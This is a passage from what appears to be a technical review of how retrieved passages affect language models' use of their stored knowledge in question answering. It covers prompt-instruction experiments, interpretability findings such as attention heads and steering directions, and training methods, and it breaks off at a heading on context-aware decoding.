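A model told to use only the context can show both suppression and adoption on the same questions. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. In one condition, all five passages were on topic but lacked the answer. In another, one of the five was a human-annotated passage in which a program had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. For instance, in a passage about the singer Tami Lynn, the program changed her name to Anne Archer.

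The prompt included an instruction to decline if the context didn't contain enough information. The models answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing from the context, but 41.6% on average when one passage was misleading. Across all the prompting methods in the study, about 60% of the answers given with a misleading passage repeated the planted name, and only 4% were correct.

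Most of the refusals didn't replace a correct answer, because the models could answer only 12% of these questions closed-book. Llama 3.1-8B did better on Natural Questions, where it answered 32.7% correctly without text. It declined all 202 questions when given five passages that lacked the answer, including the third or so that it could have answered. It gave an answer to 74% of the 202 when given the misleading passage.

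Both results are consistent with the instruction, since a model that may use only the context should decline when the context has no answer and repeat the answer when it has one, even a false one. Setiawan concludes that this kind of prompt makes models check whether the text is sufficient, not whether it is true. Asking them to reason step by step about sufficiency reduced the answer rate with misleading passages by only 3.8 percentage points, from 41.6% to 37.8%.

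### The same instruction with no text at all

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) includes one of the conditions missing from *In RAG We Trust?*. Canedo asked six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 125 questions. The models received either the facts for the question, the facts for a different question, or no facts. The facts came from a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object.

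The strict prompt told the models to answer using only the provided facts, while the permissive prompt told them to use their own knowledge as well. Scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the answer key on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Facts in the prompt | Strict | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's | 0.005 | 0.231 |
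| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

With no facts in the prompt, the strict instruction reduced the score from 0.299 to 0.035, a drop of 88%. A reworded strict prompt reduced the score further, to 0.019. Most of the apparent suppression under a strict prompt can therefore come from the instruction alone.

The right-hand column shows how unrelated facts affect models that may use their own knowledge. The unrelated facts lowered the score by 0.068 (95% confidence interval 0.039 to 0.098), which is 23% of the models' score without any facts. Replacing the right facts with unrelated ones caused a much larger loss of 0.396, but that mostly reflects the missing evidence.

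The effect also varied widely between models. GPT-5 rose from 0.334 without facts to 0.387 with unrelated ones, and GPT-5 Mini from 0.282 to 0.356, so neither showed any suppression. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost all of their score when given unrelated facts, with Haiku falling to 0.027. Together with the o1-preview result in EchoQA, this suggests that suppression under a permissive prompt depends on the model and doesn't always follow from adding text.

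Even the figure of 0.068 is confounded by prompt wording. The score of 0.299 came from a third prompt, which told the models only to answer to the best of their knowledge. Canedo warns that this difference could account for some or all of the drop. The differences among the six models are harder to explain this way, because they all received the same prompts.

### A harmful effect that came from unmatched prompts

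Canedo's study also shows how a prompt can make facts appear harmful. An earlier analysis compared the strict prompt with the right facts against the plain prompt without facts. It grouped the questions by the number of relations, or hops, in the database query that produced the answer. The facts seemed to lower the score by 0.082 on three-hop questions and by 0.338 on four-hop questions.

Canedo retracted this finding after giving both conditions the strict prompt. The facts then raised the score by 0.268 on three-hop questions and by 0.147 on four-hop questions, although the four-hop figure covers only 12 questions and could be due to chance. In the original comparison, the models were allowed to use their memory only when they had no facts, and Canedo had attributed the difference in scores to the facts.

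The mistake is easy to make because an instruction to use the provided facts makes no sense in a closed-book prompt, which provides none, so researchers naturally drop it. *In RAG We Trust?* acknowledges that its comparison has the same flaw.

Using the same strict instruction with and without text also has a drawback. Models told not to use their memory have close to zero accuracy without text, so there are almost no correct answers that adding text could turn wrong. The comparison can therefore show that text helps these models, but not whether it harms models that are allowed to use their memory. When the models were allowed to use their own knowledge, they scored 0.425 on the four-hop questions with facts and 0.545 without them. The facts may have lowered the score, but the prompts again differed, and only 4 of the 12 questions came with facts that contained the full answer.

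The study also can't show whether the strict instruction makes answers worse when the facts are right. The strict prompt required a fixed answer format and the permissive one did not, and the scoring program read the two formats differently. On the same responses, the strict prompt appeared to lower the score by 0.045 with one setting of the program and to raise it by 0.039 with another. Both differences were statistically significant.

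### Instructions that rank the sources

RAG-Stress, Zhou and colleagues' study of fifteen systems with edited passages, tests adoption with better controls. Its strict and permissive prompts differed only in the clause on which source to trust. The strict clause told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they appeared mistaken, while the permissive clause told it to prefer its own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts.

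The misleading rate is the share of a model's known questions on which it gives the planted answer. The strict clause raised this rate by an average of 11 to 14 points across all fifteen systems, depending on the dataset. The next table gives the results for TriviaQA, averaged over three positions of the answer in the passage. "Search agents" are models further trained to look things up.

| Systems | Misleading rate, strict (%) | Misleading rate, permissive (%) | Accuracy with unedited passages, strict (%) | Accuracy with unedited passages, permissive (%) |
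|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 commercial-service models | 21.9 | 9.8 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| 4 open models (7–9 billion weights) | 37.0 | 24.5 | 79.0 | 78.5 |
| 4 search agents | 48.0 | 37.6 | 83.2 | 83.3 |

Switching to the permissive clause removed more than half of the adoption in the first group, about a third in the second and about a fifth in the third. The search agents' training may have taught them to rely on documents regardless of the prompt, but they differ from the other models in too many ways to be sure. Some of the remaining adoption may also come from models following the instructions, since the permissive clause covers only well-known facts and many trivia answers are obscure.

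The clause made almost no difference to average accuracy when the passages were correct. We would expect this for known questions, because the documents and the model's own knowledge agree, so the answer should be the same whichever the model ranks first. For unknown questions, we might have expected a strict clause to help by making models accept more corrections.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with two 8-billion-parameter models and 500 questions. The strict clause made false text more harmful, raising the misleading rate from 50.5% to 64.5% for Llama 3 and from 54.2% to 63.8% for Qwen3. It had no measurable benefit with true text. On questions the models had missed closed-book, the gain rate with unedited passages went from 72.4% to 70.4% for Llama and from 72.9% to 73.0% for Qwen, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

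Several checks support the finding about adoption. Two rewordings of the clauses gave gaps close to the original, 11 to 12 points for one model and 8 to 9 for another. The effect also appeared in all fifteen systems on medical questions in English and Chinese. In the 500-question test, the two models gave the planted answer at most 0.3% of the time when the passage was unedited, so the edit caused nearly all the planted answers.

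RAG-Stress doesn't count a model as misled if it declines to answer or makes some other mistake, so it doesn't measure suppression. Its two clauses are also fairly mild, and Jeripity Venkata's instruction to ignore the document altogether had a much larger effect on GPT-5.5.

### How much the prompt can create or remove

The effect of the instruction depends on what the passage contains. With unrelated text, a strict instruction can account for the whole loss of known answers, and telling the model to state its knowledge first can reverse most of the loss that occurs without any restriction. With a false passage, the wording in RAG-Stress changed the outcome on about one known question in eight. With correct passages, changing the source clause changed average accuracy by at most about half a point.

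Human-annotated passages mostly belong to the last group, so the prompt should matter mainly for the few that lack the answer. A rough calculation shows that these few could still be important. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1-8B lost 80 of the 1,028 answers it could give from memory. Suppose 6% of those 1,028 questions came only with passages that lacked the answer, the rate of plainly wrong labels that Wang, Reimers and Gurevych found among difficult questions. If the prompt forbade answering from memory, the model would lose about 62 answers just by following that instruction. If the prompt allowed memory and the model withheld half of those answers, as Llama did with irrelevant passages in EchoQA, it would lose about 31.

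Both figures are probably too high, because most questions had several marked passages and only one needed to contain the answer. But they still show that researchers can't interpret a loss of this size without knowing the exact instruction.

The instruction also affects whether neutral text can serve as a control for the answers a model would lose anyway. Under the strict prompt in *In RAG We Trust?*, that control would give a retention rate of zero, so any passage containing the answer would appear to protect the model's knowledge. Under a permissive prompt, neutral text would still suppress some answers in models like Claude Haiku 4.5. The control therefore needs to be paired with a repeated closed-book test that gives the model the same permission to use memory.

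## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers often can't tell from a model's answers whether it recalled a fact but favored the passage, or never recalled the fact. They try to distinguish these cases by measuring and changing the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. This requires full access to the model, so most of the models they study are small and open.

### How a model recalls a fact

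The models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called the token's state, which every layer updates. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Earlier experiments linked the feed-forward networks to recalling stored facts. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads.

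On the usual account, a language model completes the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" in two steps. Early and middle feed-forward layers add stored facts to the hidden state at the landmark's name. Later attention heads then move the relevant fact, Seattle, to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. A retrieved passage could interfere with either step, by weakening the recall of the stored fact or by supplying another answer for the attention heads to move.

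### Causal tracing with and without a passage

Causal tracing measures how much a single internal state contributes to an answer:

1. Researchers run the model on the normal prompt and save its internal states.
2. They run it again with random noise added to some of the words, such as "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one of the saved states. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is that state's "indirect effect".

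Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, applied this method to prompts about simple facts, with and without a passage. GPT-4 wrote each passage as five segments of about 20 words each, and only one segment contained the answer. For the prompt "Eavan Boland was born in", one segment included the poet's birthplace, Dublin.

In Llama 2-7B, the average indirect effect of the feed-forward layers at the end of the subject's name was 0.2 without a passage and 0.0375 with one. Microsoft's Phi-2 showed a similar pattern. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that models hardly use the knowledge stored in their weights when a passage is present.

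These averages come from only 50 prompts, because tracing long prompts takes hours. The researchers also added more noise to prompts that included a passage, since they added it to the whole passage, about 100 words, as well as to the subject's name. Restoring one state in such a prompt still leaves it badly garbled, which may itself prevent a correct answer, so some of the fivefold drop could come from the noise. A fairer test would put an unrelated passage in the comparison prompts and add noise to that as well.

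Another test in the study avoids this problem by blocking the last token from attending to particular words. Without a passage, blocking the subject's name cut the probability of the answer by 95% in Llama and by nearly 60% in Phi-2. With a passage, blocking the name in the question cut it by less than 5% in both models. Blocking the answer word in the passage cut it by more, up to 20% in Llama and 25% in Phi-2.

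The name in the question clearly mattered less when the model was given a passage. But the passage about Boland also names her, so the model could have drawn on its stored facts through that mention.

All the passages contained the right answer, and the prompt instructed the models to use the context "and not prior knowledge". A model that follows this instruction doesn't need to recall anything. The instruction may have had less effect here than it would in a chatbot, since the study didn't cover models trained to follow instructions. The results suggest that models can answer with little recall when the context contains the answer, which is different from failing to give an answer they could otherwise recall.

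### Heads that favor memory or the passage

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They used only questions that the models could answer without the false sentence.

When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking the last token's attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, while blocking its attention to "France" in the false sentence made "Paris" less probable. So the model was recalling its stored answer partly from the subject's name in the false sentence. The models in the Boland example could have done the same.

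The researchers then looked for individual attention heads that favored one source. In the middle and later layers, they found "memory heads", which mostly brought the stored answer to the last token, and "context heads", which mostly brought the answer from the prompt. They then disabled a small fraction of the heads in eight models. Disabling heads that favored the prompt raised the average share of answers drawn from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and disabling heads that favored memory raised the average share drawn from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

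Jin and colleagues chose the heads using questions about capitals, and the effect did not transfer equally well to other facts. The share of answers GPT-2 XL gave from memory rose from 59% to 98% on capitals, but only from 42% to 53% on continents.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to the case of a relevant passage, GPT-2 XL received one sentence with a country's true capital and one with a false capital. It gave the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it copied the answer from the true sentence and no longer drew it from the country's name. A model that still gives a known answer after reading a good passage may therefore have copied it rather than recalled it. If so, misreading the passage can make the model wrong on a question it would have answered correctly unaided. This is a plausible cause of losses with human-annotated passages, although the evidence comes from one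 old model and very short texts.

The division into memory heads and context heads is also too simple. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) examined four influential heads in Google's Gemma 2B. Disabling any of the four made the false answer more probable when one sentence gave a false capital, but disabling two of them made it less probable when a coherent paragraph made the same kind of claim. For one head, the effect of disabling it went from +0.13 to −0.17.

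The effects of disabling several heads weren't additive either. When the prompt contained a coherent false paragraph, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Disabling the three most helpful heads raised it to 0.24, but disabling ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on what it receives from earlier layers. A label such as "memory head" therefore describes how a head behaves with one kind of prompt, and the same head may do the opposite with a retrieved document.

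### How early a false statement acts

If a model recalls the right answer and then replaces it, the right answer might be visible in the intermediate layers. Researchers look for it with the "logit lens", which converts a layer's state into word probabilities as if that layer were the last.

Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to prompts that stated false capitals. In all the model families they tested, the memorized and false answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) studied questions from the MMLU tests of general knowledge that a model had answered correctly until a false claim changed its answer to the wrong one the claim suggested. In three models, the right answer's score fell most in the last fifth of the layers.

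This pattern looks like a late override, but a failure to recall the fact could also produce it. Even without a conflict, a factual answer forms mainly in the later layers. If a false claim stopped the model from recalling a fact early on, the difference might still become readable only near the last layers.

Zhang and Lin also found that the false claim moved the model's state in a direction nearly at right angles to that of the right answer, with cosines between −0.06 and −0.15, where −1 would mean direct opposition. They infer that the claim bypasses the stored knowledge without erasing it. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, most unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so this result is weak evidence of what happened to the stored fact. The study also left out cases in which the claim did not change the model's answer, which would have been a useful comparison.

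Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, tested the recall step directly. They used vision-language models, which accept pictures and text, and facts that each model could recall when the prompt didn't contradict them. A prompt might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo and then ask where it is, either naming the tower or showing a picture of it.

For questions that named the subject, the researchers made two changes:

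1. They blocked the name in the question from attending to the false statement. The balance of probability moved strongly toward the stored answer.
2. They kept the block but reset the feed-forward outputs at the name to their values from the unblocked run. Most of the shift disappeared.

The false statement therefore worked largely by changing the output of the feed-forward layers at the subject's name, where a model normally recalls facts. This is the most direct evidence that conflicting text can weaken recall itself.

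The picture questions support this explanation. A model needs more layers to identify a subject in a picture, so the false statement may take effect too late to stop recall. Gemma 3-12B gave its stored answer about a building's country 83% of the time when given a picture and 2% when given the name. The researchers then copied the picture's state from a late layer into the first one, so that the subject was already identified from the start. This made stored answers much less frequent in that model and in the two others tested this way. However, the gap between pictures and names was small or absent in the larger Gemma 3-27B.

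The questions that named the subject contained no pictures, so the main result should be relevant to ordinary text prompts. But the researchers measured only the balance between two answers, so the altered feed-forward layers may have been adding support for the false answer as well as adding less support for the stored one. In a separate test, disabling these layers had much less effect when the subject was named than when it was pictured, which suggests that the layers contributed little to the stored answer. Paraselli and colleagues used only short false statements, so the result may not hold for long passages that support the right answer.

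### One direction for several kinds of conflict

Heads change roles between prompts, but a model's overall state may shift in a more consistent way. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, looked for a single internal direction that controls which source a model uses. They compared states at the end of the prompt for questions that a model answered correctly in several wordings but got wrong with a false passage:

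v = average state without the passage − average state with the passage

While the model processes a new prompt, they add a multiple of this direction at one layer:

new state = old state + α·v

A positive α pushes the model toward its stored answer, and a negative α pushes it toward the passage. On altered Natural Questions passages, this steering raised Llama 3.1-8B's share of stored answers from 33.7% to 56.8%. The share rose from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma 2-9B, but only from 46.5% to 54.6% in Qwen3-8B.

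The direction also worked on other datasets without refitting, though not equally well. Steering raised Llama's share of stored answers from 16% to 84% on one set of false paragraphs, but only from 36% to 39% on another set of altered facts. Steering failed on some questions. When a false prompt placed the George V Coast in Africa, even strong steering didn't bring back "Antarctica".

In the most informative control, Lou and colleagues repeated the procedure for finding the direction with passages that supported the right answer and with irrelevant ones. The table shows how often the model gave its stored answer to a contradicting prompt without steering, and how many percentage points steering with each direction added to that rate.

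| Test set | Stored answers without steering (%) | Gain with direction from false passages | Gain with direction from supporting passages | Gain with direction from irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.9 | +70.6 | +56.7 | +58.1 |
| MacNoise | 46.2 | +27.3 | +20.9 | +15.9 |
| CounterFact | 36.0 | +18.4 | +10.1 | +13.1 |
| MemoTrap | 67.1 | +17.0 | +4.6 | +8.2 |

The direction from false passages worked best on all four sets, which the researchers take as evidence that it captures competition between sources. But the three directions were very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90, and the direction from irrelevant passages produced 48% to 82% of the full improvement. Most of the change in the model's state therefore seems to occur whenever the prompt contains a passage, even one with no rival answer. That would fit the behavioral finding that unrelated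 text can suppress known answers.

However, a simpler explanation may be that steering works partly by hiding the passage from the later layers, since adding v makes the state more like that of a prompt without a passage.

Steering toward memory also lowered accuracy on questions that the model had answered correctly without a conflicting passage, from 100% to between 81% and 98%, depending on the dataset. These losses of 2% to 19% are about as large as the losses of known answers with human-annotated passages, so a system that steered every answer toward memory could easily lose more correct answers than it recovered.

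The paper also reports that steering models toward the passage raised their scores on retrieval tasks. The passages in one task, RGB, are deliberately false, and this evaluation counted the passages' false answers as correct. Llama's score on RGB rose from 62% to 82%, which means it repeated more falsehoods. On CRAG, which uses ordinary web passages, the four models gained only 1 to 3 points.

### Whether a model can report its source

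If a model kept a usable record of where each answer came from, a system could check the answers that came from doubtful passages. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested what determines which source a model reports for its answer. They gave four models one-sentence documents about simple facts and, after each answer, asked the model whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

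As a model processes text, it saves intermediate results for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. The researchers changed these saved results after the model had answered but before asking it for its source. For example, a model read that the capital of France was Tokyo, answered "Tokyo", and named the document as its source. Removing the saved results for the document, or replacing them with those of an irrelevant document, never changed the reported source. The model had access to the replacement document, since it could quote it.

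Next, the researchers paired runs that had the same question and answer, such as "Paris", but the document supported the answer in one run and was irrelevant in the other. They copied the saved results for the question and answer from one run into the other. The model's reported source always switched to match the run that the results came from. The report therefore depends on traces that the model leaves while answering, rather than on rereading the document.

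Part of the trace forms before the answer. Copying only the results for the question changed at least 87% of reports in the two smaller models. In each of the 32-billion-parameter models, it changed every report in one direction but at most 14% in the other.

This evidence doesn't show that the reports are accurate. The researchers kept only the runs in which the model reported the source they expected. When a document stated that the capital of France was Paris, they expected the model to name the document, although it could have recalled the answer from memory. The trace may indicate only that a supporting document was present. With human-annotated passages, the passage and the model's memory usually both contain the right answer, so such a report wouldn't reveal which one the model had used.

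Afendulev and colleagues also steered the saved results while the models were answering. Even though the prompt told the models to use the false document, 71% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 51% of Qwen3-8B's switched to the stored fact. Random changes of the same size switched at most 4% of answers. So in many cases, the models could still produce the stored fact even though they would normally have followed the document.

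### An explanation of the opposite failure

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied answers that contradicted accurate retrieved text or added unsupported claims. It traced these errors to the model losing information that certain attention heads had copied from the text, and to later feed-forward layers adding too much stored knowledge. Researchers sometimes use this mechanism to explain over-reliance on context, but it would make a model rely on context too little.

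The evidence is partly correlational. In Llama 2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads scored lower on a measure of context use when the answer departed from the retrieved text. But researchers also disturbed the heads that copy from the text and amplified the feed-forward layers suspected of contributing to these errors. This lowered the probability of truthful answers much more than similar changes to other parts of the model did, so these heads and layers do seem to affect whether an answer follows the text.

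Jeripity Venkata attributes unrelated text's suppression of stored knowledge to the model copying too little and adding too much stored knowledge. These two faults can't explain that result, because they would make the model more likely to keep an answer it already knew.

*CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) describes the same kind of failure as *ReDeEP*. In one example, a passage gave 1980 as the start of the "right to buy" scheme, but the model answered 1979 from memory. Ma and colleagues tracked the correct answer's rank through the model's layers in 500 Natural Questions examples where the passage conflicted with the model's memory. In 282 of them, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but wasn't the final answer. They think later feed-forward layers overwrote it with stored knowledge, though they accept that some changes of rank may be part of normal reasoning.

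A failure to copy could still contribute to losses where the passage contains the right answer but the model gives a wrong one from memory. Such failures should be less common when the model has already stored the right answer. Sun and colleagues found that in those cases a model copied from the text more accurately, and its later feed-forward layers added less stored knowledge, than when it made these errors.

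### Overridden or never recalled

The experiments give good evidence that many stored answers remain recoverable after a model reads a false statement. It is harder to show that the model had recalled those answers before the researchers intervened. Disabling heads and steering both change the computation, so the intervention may have made recall possible. For example, Lou and colleagues steered Llama at layer 10 of 32, so most of the layers could still retrieve the fact afterward.

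The best evidence for an override comes from the heads that Jin and colleagues disabled, which were mostly in the middle and later layers, after much of the feed-forward recall. If disabling them brings back the right answer, some of the stored information was probably available in the original run too. Paraselli and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a false statement weakens recall at its source. Both effects could occur in the same model, with the false statement weakening the stored answer and the later heads then promoting the false one. For short false statements, partial recall followed by competition between the two answers fits the results better than either full recall or none.

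A human-annotated passage usually contains the right answer, so there is often no competing answer to override the one the model learned in training. In these cases, limited evidence suggests that the model instead recalls less of what it learned. GPT-2 XL copied the right capital when a sentence supplied it, and the subject's name in the question had little effect on Llama 2 and Phi-2 once they had a passage. A model that relies on copying in this way would lose an answer it knew whenever it misread the passage, without comparing the passage with its memory.

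Researchers could test this on questions that a model answers correctly alone but incorrectly when given a human-annotated passage. They would save the feed-forward outputs at the subject's name from the closed-book run and insert them into the run with the passage. If this restored the right answer more often than inserting outputs from an unrelated question did, weakened recall would be a likely cause of the errors. If it didn't restore the right answer, the logit lens could show whether that answer had ranked first at an earlier layer before another answer replaced it.

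## Studies that change training, decoding or the decision to retrieve

Researchers can also test a suspected cause by changing it. If a model loses fewer known answers when researchers change its training, change its decoding, or withhold some passages, that intervention affects the losses. But an intervention that helps doesn't always reveal why the model was losing answers. Training on passages might help because the model defers to them less, or because it reads them better. Most of these studies also report accuracy over all questions together, so a lower gain rate can hide a higher retention rate.

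### How instruction tuning changes reliance on text

A base model usually goes through instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and good responses. Cheng and colleagues suspected that this stage teaches models to answer either from the supplied text or from memory, but not from both. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) repeatedly measured how often Llama 2-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B gave the answer in a false text as instruction tuning progressed. Their tests included altered biographies of 500 real people and 400 questions about invented world events. They also told the models to end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

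Reliance on the text rose at first and then fell. For Llama 2-7B, it went from 30% to 60%, then back to about 35%. The peak often came well before the model had seen all the training examples once. Scores on standard benchmarks, including SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage, kept improving after the peak. Telling the models to put the text ahead of their own knowledge didn't prevent the fall.

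Goyal and colleagues explain the pattern with two kinds of training example. In one, the text says that Emmy loved playing the violin and the question asks what instrument she played. The model has no stored information about Emmy, so it can answer only from the text. In the other, the text and the question are about Einstein, and the model can answer from the text or from memory.

The examples a model does badly on influence its training most. Under the usual training objective, each example raises the right answer's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Suppose p starts at 0.1 for the Emmy example and 0.6 for the Einstein example. Then 1 − p is 0.9 and 0.4, so the Emmy example dominates and the model learns to use the text. If p later reaches 0.95 for Emmy and 0.8 for Einstein, 1 − p falls to 0.05 and 0.2, so the Einstein example dominates,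 and the model can improve on it by drawing more on memory.

Goyal and colleagues derived this behavior mathematically for a single-layer transformer. They also ruled out some simpler explanations, since they still saw the fall after removing training facts that overlapped with the test questions, and after training only on examples that came with a text.

They treat the fall as a failure, because a user who supplies new information usually wants the model to use it. When the model already knows the answer and the passage is false, the same change is an improvement. The results count against the simple claim that instruction tuning creates over-reliance on context, since its later stages undid most of the reliance the early stage had added. The results also suggest that the mix of training examples matters. A human-annotated passage paired with a question the model can already answer resembles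 the Einstein example, so training on many such pairs should make a model draw more on memory.

These tests always offered a rival answer, so they measure whether a model adopts it. They don't show whether tuning keeps a model from answering from its own knowledge when the text is unrelated, the behavior Cheng and colleagues were trying to explain.

### Released models before and after tuning

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. Each false fact appeared either in one sentence or in a short, coherent passage. For example, one sentence said that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and the passage added that he had joined the NBA. The table shows how often the models followed the false text, in percent.

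| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Coherent passage, base | Coherent passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Instruction tuning made the models much more likely to reject a bare false statement but barely changed their response to a coherent passage, which is closer to what a retriever supplies. Mostly the same attention heads influenced whether the models followed the prompt, both before and after tuning. In the base models, disabling the five heads that contributed most to following the prompt made the models follow a false sentence 31 to 83 percentage points less often, while disabling random heads in the later layers had almost no effect. The tendency to follow the prompt therefore exists before instruction tuning, which mostly adjusts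 its strength.

The effect of tuning on how much a model relies on its prompt varies between models. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that tuned models were generally no easier to sway with contradictory text than their base versions. But the tuned Qwen3-8B agreed with the belief stated in its prompt 18.1% more often than the base model did. Fouilhé and colleagues likewise found that later training made Qwen3 models rely less on memory.

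Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* that instruction tuning made models worse at extracting and understanding information from a user's text when the prompt was in chat format. A model with this weakness could misread a good passage and get wrong a question it could answer without retrieval, even when no passage is wrong.

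### Training models to follow the text

The clearest evidence that training can make a model rely too much on supplied text comes from *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026). It fine-tuned Qwen3 models of several sizes on questions about health, economics, law and psychology, and varied the amount of text accompanying the questions. Training with more text raised accuracy when the test prompt included supporting text, but generally lowered it when the prompt had no text or had text that conflicted with the right answer. The pattern held across subjects and model sizes.

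Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models trained with passages used passages better, but stored less knowledge in their weights and drew on it less. Storing less knowledge can lower accuracy, and this is a different problem from over-reliance on passages because no change to the prompt can recover a fact the model never stored.

Some researchers train models to follow the text they are given, for uses where the documents should take priority over the model's memory. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, built a set of 99,094 altered passages for this training. A program replaces the answer in a real passage with another name and makes the new name the training target. In a passage about Lourdes, it replaces Saint Bernadette Soubirous with Kiyomori as the person to whom the Virgin Mary appeared.

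Every example in this set counts the passage's answer as right and an answer from memory as wrong, so training on these examples alone would reward a model for always copying the passage and give it no practice in recognizing a bad one. Ju and colleagues haven't yet trained a model on the set, so its effect is unknown. Some alterations are also easy to spot. One passage places Amritsar in Illinois and mentions the "Amritsar White Sox", so a model might learn to copy odd names rather than to rely on documents.

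*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds false passages to the training data to counter the drift toward memory that Goyal and colleagues described. Results from similar data suggest that the effect is limited. When Goyal and colleagues trained models on passages with swapped names, the models followed altered passages more often on similar question-answering tasks, but the improvement didn't carry over to other kinds of conflict between the text and the models' memory.

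### Training models to resist the text

Other researchers train models to keep their own answers when the retrieved text doesn't help. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-13B on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and about 500 from each of two sets of multi-step questions. Each question came with the top search result, a low-ranked result, or a passage retrieved for a different question, with equal probability. The target was always the right answer, so the model had to use the passage when it helped and answer from memory when it didn't.

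In one example, Llama 2-13B was asked who plays Jason on *General Hospital*. It correctly named Steve Burton without retrieval, but answered wrongly when given text about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played a character called Cooper.

Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of passages. With random passages, these models did about as well as models fine-tuned without any passages. With the top search results, they did better than those models and better than models that were not fine-tuned and only saw examples in the prompt. Training on the mixture also made models much more robust than training on the top results alone.

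A random passage is easy to recognize, because it is about something else. A false passage on the right topic is harder. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) addresses this case with a method called Knowledgeable-R1. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers and training makes the better ones more probable:

1. The model answers each question several times without the passage and several times with it.
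2. Each answer receives a reward that depends on whether it is correct.
3. The method pools the two sets of answers. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the pool's average, divided by the pool's standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable when the passage is in the prompt, including answers that the model originally gave without it.

Suppose a passage is false, all four answers given with it are wrong, and three of the four given without it are right. The average reward is 3/8, and each right answer from memory has an advantage of about +1.3. Training then teaches the model to give that answer even when the prompt includes the false passage. A wrong answer from memory has an advantage of about −0.8, but the method multiplies this by a factor between 0.01 and 1 so that occasional errors don't train the model not to use its memory.

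On questions paired with one set of false passages, accuracy was 8.1% with ordinary RAG prompting, 19.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning with passages, 25.8% when the model answered without passages, and 37.3% after this training. Falling back on the original closed-book answers could not by itself raise accuracy above 25.8%, so the training must also have improved something else. It may have improved the model's closed-book knowledge, which the method rewards separately. The model may also have learned to use clues that remained in the altered text.

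The paper reports no loss of accuracy when the passages were fully accurate. If so, a model can learn to resist false text and still benefit from true text. This fits the theory of source selection, in which a model gains only if it has some sign of which source is more reliable. Rewarding right answers on a mixture of good and bad passages encourages a model to learn such signs, whereas rewarding it for always following the text doesn't.

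### Robust training and stronger models

The benefit of elaborate training seems to shrink as models improve. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained an older and a newer Llama model in several ways and tested both with five retrieved passages per question. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer, averaged over four question sets.

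| Passages used in training | Llama 2-7B | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.2 | 34.8 |
| Top-ranked passage | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| Passage containing the answer, if found | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| Random choice from the retrieved passages | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Passage retrieved for another question | 39.8 | 45.9 |
| Mixture proposed by Yoran and colleagues | 40.7 | 47.8 |
| Several kinds, with a penalty for uneven results | 46.7 | 46.9 |

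The most elaborate method in the table beat training on the top-ranked passage by 5 points with Llama 2 but did 2 points worse with Llama 3. Ding and colleagues found that passages containing the answer were the best training material for models with up to about 3 billion weights, while randomly chosen passages worked better for larger models.

Most of the improvement over the untrained models probably comes from shorter answers rather than robustness. Llama 2's 2.2% reflects a scoring rule that rejects any answer with extra words, and fine-tuning teaches a model to answer briefly. The comparison also has no closed-book condition, so it can't show which method best preserved answers the models could already give without retrieval. Llama 3 is now an old model too, and the trend might not continue in newer ones.

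### Context-aware decoding

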